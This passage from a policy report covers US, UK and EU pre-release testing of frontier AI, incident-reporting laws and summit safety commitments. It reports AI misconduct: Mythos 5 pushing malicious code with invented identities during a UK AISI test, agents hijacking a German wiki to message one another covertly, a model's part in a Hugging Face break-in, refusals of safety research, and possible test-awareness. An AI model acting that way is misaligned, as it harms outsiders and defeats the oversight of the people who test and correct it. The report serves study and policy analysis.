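5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
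6. The developer releases the model, without needing a licence.

News reports have often described the fourth step imprecisely. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), for instance, described access at least 30 days before a model reaches the public. Under the order, 30 days is the maximum, and the period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, who may have it for weeks before the public does. A developer could therefore comply with the order by giving the government access for two days, and could still comply if its model reached the public three months after the government first saw it.

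The second and third steps leave developers unsure whether their next model will pass. The threshold is secret, so a company cannot find out by running the tests itself. It has to ask the agencies, which decide how much to tell it. Companies wanted an early answer, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), because a month of review affects a launch date.

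The order is also unclear about the NSA director's role. It assigns "such a determination" to the director after a clause about setting the threshold, but the later clause on individual models mentions only "the Federal Government". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both jobs, setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, with no outside check for technical mistakes. The article proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have government contracts and secure buildings, and they do not depend on developers for funding, though an extra reviewer would take up time in a process that may last only 30 days. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

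Choosing trusted partners raises a similar problem because the order contains no criteria. A bank or power company that gets a strong model a month early can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool, an advantage that competitors left off the list lack. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Developers also have an interest in who is chosen. Morrison Foerster lists the chance to shape these networks among the practical advantages of taking part, alongside credibility with national security agencies.

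A developer that joins gets little legal protection. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company could not use it to sue if a review overran or an official leaked the results. The government's 30-day limit is therefore a promise, like the company's agreement to provide access.

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. If a model under review finds hundreds of flaws in widely used software, testers will need a body like this to send them to.

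### The unpublished August framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework before the White House completed it, Axios reported. At the meeting on 4 August, officials went through the completed version with a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. Because the administration kept the text private, the public account comes from unnamed people who were briefed.

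Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites those people as saying that a covered model must be closed (its weights are not public), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Before the meeting, Chris Lehane of OpenAI had called for a framework with "defined criteria, timelines". By this account, the companies got a 30-day timeline but few criteria, unless the classified threshold supplies them. A group of officials from several parts of the administration would carry out each review, with no single office in charge.

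Officials also asked for models as close to public release as possible instead of early checkpoints. This is slightly at odds with the order, which invites developers to come forward while a model is under development, although a developer could ask early whether its model is covered and hand it over close to release. Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems. A company can tighten a filter in 30 days, but retraining a large model may take much longer.

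During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", in Axios' words. This could equally mean the developer's staff or the government's. Nolan reads it as the developer's. If so, it may be the most demanding part of the framework, because companies use unreleased models for their own work, and one such model took part in the Hugging Face attack. If it means government staff, the rule mainly protects the company's secrets.

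Because the framework excludes open models, it does not cover the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Those companies would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review anyway, and American testers can examine the published weights, as they did with GLM-5.2. An American developer that plans to publish weights is a harder case, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Officials told the industry at the 4 August meeting that they might add open models later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Sources told Mitchell that the framework was evolving, and a policy analyst, Sam Hammond, filed a public records request for a copy.

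### How UK AISI works, and its dependence on Washington

British testers have no equivalent of the executive order and rely on the companies' agreement. They have also published more about named American models. For example, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, describes its work with Anthropic on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The testers examined whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. Unlike a test of whether a model can hack a network, this concerns what it will do when it has the opportunity.

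UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage in the snapshot or in the other models it tested. However, the snapshot and an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, frequently refused to help with safety research, giving reasons such as concern about the direction of the work or about involvement in their own training. These refusals are a practical problem for a company that wants to use its models to make later models safer, and a test of hacking skill would not find them. The snapshot was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention unprompted in its reasoning that it might be in a test. UK AISI did not say how long its test lasted, so the length can't be compared with the American 30 days.

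In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), the news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

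On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". This policy might explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Politico's report concerned the later models. And UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 in July, after its US review, even though only American organisations could use it.

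On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had since dropped the request and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute would keep its pre-release access, as Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

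The episode lasted about a month, but it showed that Britain needs consent from both the developer and the US government for pre-release access, and that either can withdraw it at short notice. The timing was also unfortunate, because the first model UK AISI missed was the successor to one that had just behaved worse in UK AISI's tests than any earlier model.

### The July testing incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a routine cyber test. Staff found that a model had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August.

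The test compared two practice networks by running seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so no model had to break out of containment. In 10 runs, the models went beyond the task and took 19 separate actions that affected outsiders. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

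Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3 per cent. These rates are hard to interpret because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although it misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed.

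This was not strictly a pre-release test. Anthropic was already offering Mythos 5 to invited customers through a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI stressed that nobody could buy the models in the configuration it tested. That is only partly reassuring for Mythos 5, because the version for invited customers also lacked the safety filters that Anthropic builds into Fable 5, the related model for general use. The testers had the kind of access they get before a release, so the same accident could have happened in a pre-release test.

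UK AISI's August report acknowledged that its testers had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models improved. They had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and they had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. The report said the institute had informed GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, as well as the users the model had contacted and other affected parties. The institute planned an outside review by METR and promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. According to iTnews, staff also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour they might have missed.

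Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discussed the British case alongside incidents the company had disclosed on 30 July, in which a contractor's faulty set-up had given Claude models internet access. Ticong reported that the company accepted that both security controls and the model's behaviour were at fault, and that it paused some external cyber evaluations. The pause was a sensible precaution, but it meant that a bad test result led to less outside testing for a while.

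On 23 October, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate investigations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the most serious transcript in detail and then the other eight. UK AISI's investigation, introduced by AISI (2026), considered how far failures of alignment contributed to the incident. Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic has an interest in blaming the test, and UK AISI in blaming the model, so it helps that each had already accepted part of the blame.

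The British researchers went beyond the original records by replaying the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model's written reasoning often described its targets as simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

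This finding affects how governments should read any pre-release test. Nearly all such tests take place in artificial settings, so a developer can respond to an alarming result by pointing out that the model's reasoning treated the people involved as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count the behaviour as important evidence anyway. The July test supports this advice, because the model acted against real people whom its reasoning described as simulated.

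Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. Anthropic had earlier reported severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5, but warned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two sides disagree about the cause of the improvement, which may be better training or the newer models' greater awareness that they are being evaluated. If awareness explains much of the improvement, a government testing the next model before release could see good behaviour that customers will not get.

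## Reports the law requires, and how they differ from voluntary disclosure

A developer can decline the voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409 and can usually choose what to say in a briefing. A few laws, however, require disclosure. In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted one.

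### The four parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and a penalty, and each affects what a company can keep to itself. If the trigger is an injury, the company can stay silent about an attack that hurt nobody. The recipient affects how much detail the company can give, because it can describe a working attack to a government office in confidence but not on its website. The deadline and the date it is counted from limit how long the company can hold back bad news. The penalty matters most when an honest report would do the company more harm than a fine would.

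### The EU's Model Report

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

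The Act describes the duties only in general terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details, and companies may sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act, but it can argue about what the Act requires. The Act's article on these models does not include the Code's deadlines, so a fine for a late incident report would probably have to be based on the Act's vaguer phrase, "without undue delay".

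A company that signs must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make that reasoning fail. It also includes all test results relevant to those risks and describes how the company ran and scored the tests, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards. For each of these tests, the company attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

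This gives officials much more than a one-page briefing does, and the original results stay in the file however a policy adviser summarises them. Because the samples are random, the company can't choose only the runs that support its case, although five samples are too few to catch rare behaviour.

The company may not redact the report unless a national security law that applies to it requires redactions. That exception could matter more now that American agencies run classified cyber tests. A US developer might know that its model crossed the secret threshold but be unable to tell EU regulators.

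The Code also lets a company send its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must immediately send an interim report that gives its reasons for going ahead and describes any important changes in the wider risk landscape. The AI Office may therefore receive the company's conclusion up to three weeks before the supporting evidence, while customers are already using the model.

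Companies must update the report when something seriously undermines their reasoning, such as an incident or a new ability. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. The public gets only a summary, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

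### Serious incidents and staged reports

The Code has shorter deadlines for harm that has already happened. The clock starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

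A company gets longer to report a death than a hack, probably because early warning of a hack lets other organisations defend themselves while the attack is still spreading, and because it may take days to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death.

The Code splits the report into stages because no company can fully explain a complex incident in two days. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what the company has done or recommends that officials do. It does not have to include the root cause. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that its model caused the harm. It must record any missing facts as not yet available, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also stresses. An engineer can therefore write "cause unknown" on the second day without breaking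 the rules, and officials can warn other utilities while the investigation continues.

The company then sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds the root cause, including the model outputs and failed safeguards that contributed, and any related pattern of near misses. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the risk. The company largely decides when it has done this, but it gains little from delay because it has to keep sending intermediate reports until then. Reporting in stages could also help with unfinished research results.

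The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It sets no separate deadline for reporting one. The AI Office learns of a near miss only if the company mentions it in connection with a serious incident, or if it undermines the reasoning in the Model Report and forces an update. Officials may therefore learn of a near miss months later, although it could have been as informative about the model as a real accident.

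### The German wiki and the unreleased model

In 2026 outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before saying anything publicly. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was late.

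It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. If the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning of it, but otherwise the Code may have set no deadline. The case also showed that deadlines don't help when nobody notices an incident, because the company can't report it.

The Hugging Face break-in raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that a company has not released. The Next Web reports that the Act's duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model it had never released. The Code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026),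 in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. By mid-October the EU was investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and there were doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment (Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)).

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

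The law's triggers are narrower than the EU's in most respects. They cover:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

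Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been hurt and nothing has been destroyed. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in that way. A company's lawyers could dispute every part of that definition.

SB 53 requires more reporting on unreleased models than the EU rules do. An incident report must state whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are normally due every three months, as Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes, though the statute lets a developer set another reasonable schedule. The summaries could give California warning about a model months before its release,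 but they can cover only what the company looked for.

The public will not see these documents. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law and required the emergency office to set up a confidential channel for the summaries. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, while the maximum EU fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover.

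### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was not yet in force in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Hochul weakened the legislators' original approach after technology companies pressed for changes. The final text adopts several of California's definitions. Incident reports contain the same items as in California, as listed by IRMI: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use.

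New York's deadline is much shorter. A developer has 72 hours to report after determining that an incident occurred (Fisher Phillips), or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Because the 72 hours start only at that determination, a company that investigates for two weeks before reaching a conclusion could report on day 17 and still say it met the deadline, although a regulator might reply that it should have known sooner.

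Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk, so a developer might eventually file only once.

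### Attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act (National Law Review). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only Congress or the courts could remove these reporting duties. The federal government can still challenge the law in court or attach conditions to federal money.

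Members of Congress produced at least two drafts in 2026 that would override state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

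Neither draft had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard has become possible. For now, developers should plan to file in New York from January.

### The OECD's voluntary questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched a reporting framework to show how companies apply the code. Companies answer the same seven-part questionnaire, on topics such as finding risks, information security, governance and labelling AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers.

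None of the four parts of a legal duty binds a company that answers the questionnaire. The company chooses whether to take part, and it faces no fine for a vague answer. Its answers go to the public, so it has good reason to leave out anything a rival or an attacker could use. The questions cover how a company handles incidents in general, so it can answer all of them without mentioning a particular incident.

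Still, the framework lets anyone compare how two companies answered the same question, whereas the full EU Model Reports stay with the AI Office. It also reaches companies in countries without such laws. Japanese firms including Fujitsu, NEC and NTT answered in the first round alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An official in a small country could start with these answers to see what normal practice looks like, but would learn almost nothing about what the newest model can do.

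### One incident under each regime

In the earlier example, testers found in March 2027 that a checkpoint could break into a water utility's control software. The company would not have to file an incident report anywhere for that discovery alone, because nothing has happened yet. The finding would appear in the EU Model Report if the company released the model, and perhaps in California's summary of internal risks.

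Suppose the company does release the model, and an agent running on it later breaks into a real utility without anyone's instruction. The agent destroys the pumps, and untreated water makes several people ill. After 48 hours the company sees from its logs that its model was connected to the utility and suspects that the model caused the damage. After 120 hours engineers confirm that it did. The company resolves the incident on day 50. The table assumes that all the laws apply and that the American deadlines run only from confirmation, which is the reading most favourable to the company.

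| Regime | Clock starts | First report due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Hour 48 | Hour 96 (day 4) | Intermediate by day 32, final by day 110 |
| California, if people are still in danger | Hour 120 | Hour 144 (day 6), to a suitable authority | The ordinary report below |
| New York, if people are still in danger | Hour 120 | Hour 144 (day 6) | No fixed schedule |
| New York, ordinary case | Hour 120 | Hour 192 (day 8) | No fixed schedule |
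| California, ordinary case | Hour 120 | Day 20 | No fixed schedule; the company may amend its report |
| OECD questionnaire | Never | None | Whatever the company chooses to add next time |

The AI Office receives the first report. Its two-day deadline is longer than the 24 hours allowed by the American laws, but it starts while the company still has only a suspicion. If the agent had damaged the pumps only briefly, the disruption would not have been "irreversible", and the EU deadline would have moved to day 7 under the rule for cyberattacks. If nobody had fallen ill, the American laws might not have required a report.

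### Cost, thin reports and leaks

Companies complain about the cost of repeated filings. During the drafting of the EU Code, industry lobbyists asked to file updates only after a major shift in a model's risks, not on a fixed schedule. The experts who chaired the drafting replied, in effect, that the burden would fall on few companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to revise it. The objection is weak for the largest developers, which need most of these tests anyway to decide whether to release a model. It is stronger for a smaller company with a model well behind the frontier.

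A company can also comply while revealing little. An American incident report needs only a short statement, and even a long EU report relies on the company's own tests. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said of OpenAI's wiki filing that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Whatever the companies had filed by then evidently did not settle these basic facts.

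Follow-up questions help only if staff have time to read the answers. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Safety unit. Uuk describes an open letter, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, that calls for the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. That seems better than longer reports, which would give the same few people more to read.

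Leaks are a more serious worry, because a full Model Report may describe both a dangerous ability and the weak points of the safeguards around it. The EU rules provide for secure delivery and confidential treatment, and California exempts its incident reports from public records requests. These protections reduce the risk, but California can share a report with several branches of government, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. A staged report helps a little, because officials can act on the initial warning before anyone writes down exactly how the attack worked.

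Companies may keep these reports vague for fear of lawsuits, as they may with briefings. The EU Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not bind an American court, and a detailed root cause analysis would help anyone suing the company.

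## What companies prepare for summits: promises, evidence and leaders' meetings

Companies come to AI summits because the hosts invite them and because heads of government will be there. No law requires them to bring anything. Some promise, for example, to publish a safety framework. Some contribute evidence, meaning research and test results that governments can read before they meet. A few chief executives also meet presidents and prime ministers, often over a meal and with no agreed record.

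Hosts fix a summit's date many months ahead, and the date affects promises, evidence and leaders' meetings differently. Every signer must accept a promise's wording by the day of the ceremony, which gives the most reluctant company a lot of influence over the text. People assembling evidence must stop weeks earlier to leave time for review, while the models they describe keep improving. Leaders' meetings take less preparation and tend to follow the news of the previous few weeks.

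### The policies Britain requested before Bletchley

In the weeks before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies. The request covered nine areas, including how a company would test its models, protect their weights and handle reports of vulnerabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that answered. The answers came out on 27 October, five days before the summit opened, along with a government guide to good practice in the same areas.

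A short deadline suited this request because the companies mainly had to describe what they already did or planned to do, which policy staff can write in a few weeks. Every company answered the same questions, so officials could compare their answers.

Another promise from Bletchley was harder to keep. Four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given UK AISI that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Testing requires contracts, secure computers and a model at the right stage of development, and signing a summit pledge doesn't provide them.

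### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the large American developers alongside Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris almost nine months later.

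AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which required companies to do more than describe current practice. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It would also set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If it could not bring the risk back down, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

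The companies also agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, as appropriate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in the United States, so their home government is the American one. It is therefore the main recipient of the most useful information under this promise, even though the companies made it in front of many governments. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, still needed American consent to test new models in September 2026.

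Four more companies joined the commitments later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page added new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. A month after the summit, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table follows the company-by-company list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

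| Position in March 2025 | Signed in Seoul | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

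The deadline clearly prompted some companies to publish their frameworks. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all did so in the first ten days of February 2025, which is hard to explain without the summit. The deadline mattered less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had adopted their policies in 2023. Mistral missed the deadline even though the summit was in its home city.

A company could also publish on time without keeping the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the sixteen original signers had fallen short of at least one component. These included Meta and xAI, although both had published something.

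METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still counted twelve companies with a framework, so those that missed the deadline had apparently not adopted one ten months later. These companies include Zhipu, now called Z.ai. American officials tested its GLM-5.2 model after its release in June 2026. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework for models with systemic risk, but the full document goes to the AI Office, not the public.

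The companies that did publish frameworks have kept changing them, which the Seoul commitments allow if the companies explain why. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and xAI replaced its draft that August. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.0 when leaders met in Paris. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 in February 2026, three revisions by the end of May, and version 3.4 since then. Anyone relying on a promise from a past summit therefore needs to check which version is in force. California requires large developers by law to publish a framework, so the Seoul promise matters most for companies that such laws don't cover.

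### New Delhi: usage data and languages

The voluntary commitments companies made at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 reflected its focus on development and wide access. Frontier developers and Indian AI companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, which governments could use to plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen testing of models in more languages and cultural settings.

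Neither promise deals with severe risks, but the first could give officials information they cannot easily get elsewhere. Only the developer can see what millions of people ask its model to do. A labour ministry that relies on employment statistics will notice changes in work much later. But each company chooses the categories and the period it reports on, so two developers' figures may not be comparable.

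### The White House Accord

President Trump obtained a broader promise at a White House lunch on 29 September 2026. He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has one page of terms and one page of signatures.

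Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control under the accord:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

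The companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Three of the signers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed incidents in which models being tested did roughly that.

All the reports in this arrangement go to the company's own board. Mascellino describes no layer that sends anything to a government, so the safety agreement the president signed gives officials no new information. It also creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves, though he was considering a 10-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

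The signers disagreed about how much they had settled. The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the text as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Both sides had reasons to want a signing that week. The Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents, which Sam Altman had declined to attend, was the next day, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Given that deadline, it is unsurprising that the text is one page long and leaves the details for later. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the accord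 may become more specific.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video, and produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

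The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The declaration was open to new endorsements. On 10 November the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, without Sakana AI.

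The wording varied too. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification, which would mean checking what companies report. The extra word matters little in a text without penalties, but it suggests that officials were still editing around the time of the signing.

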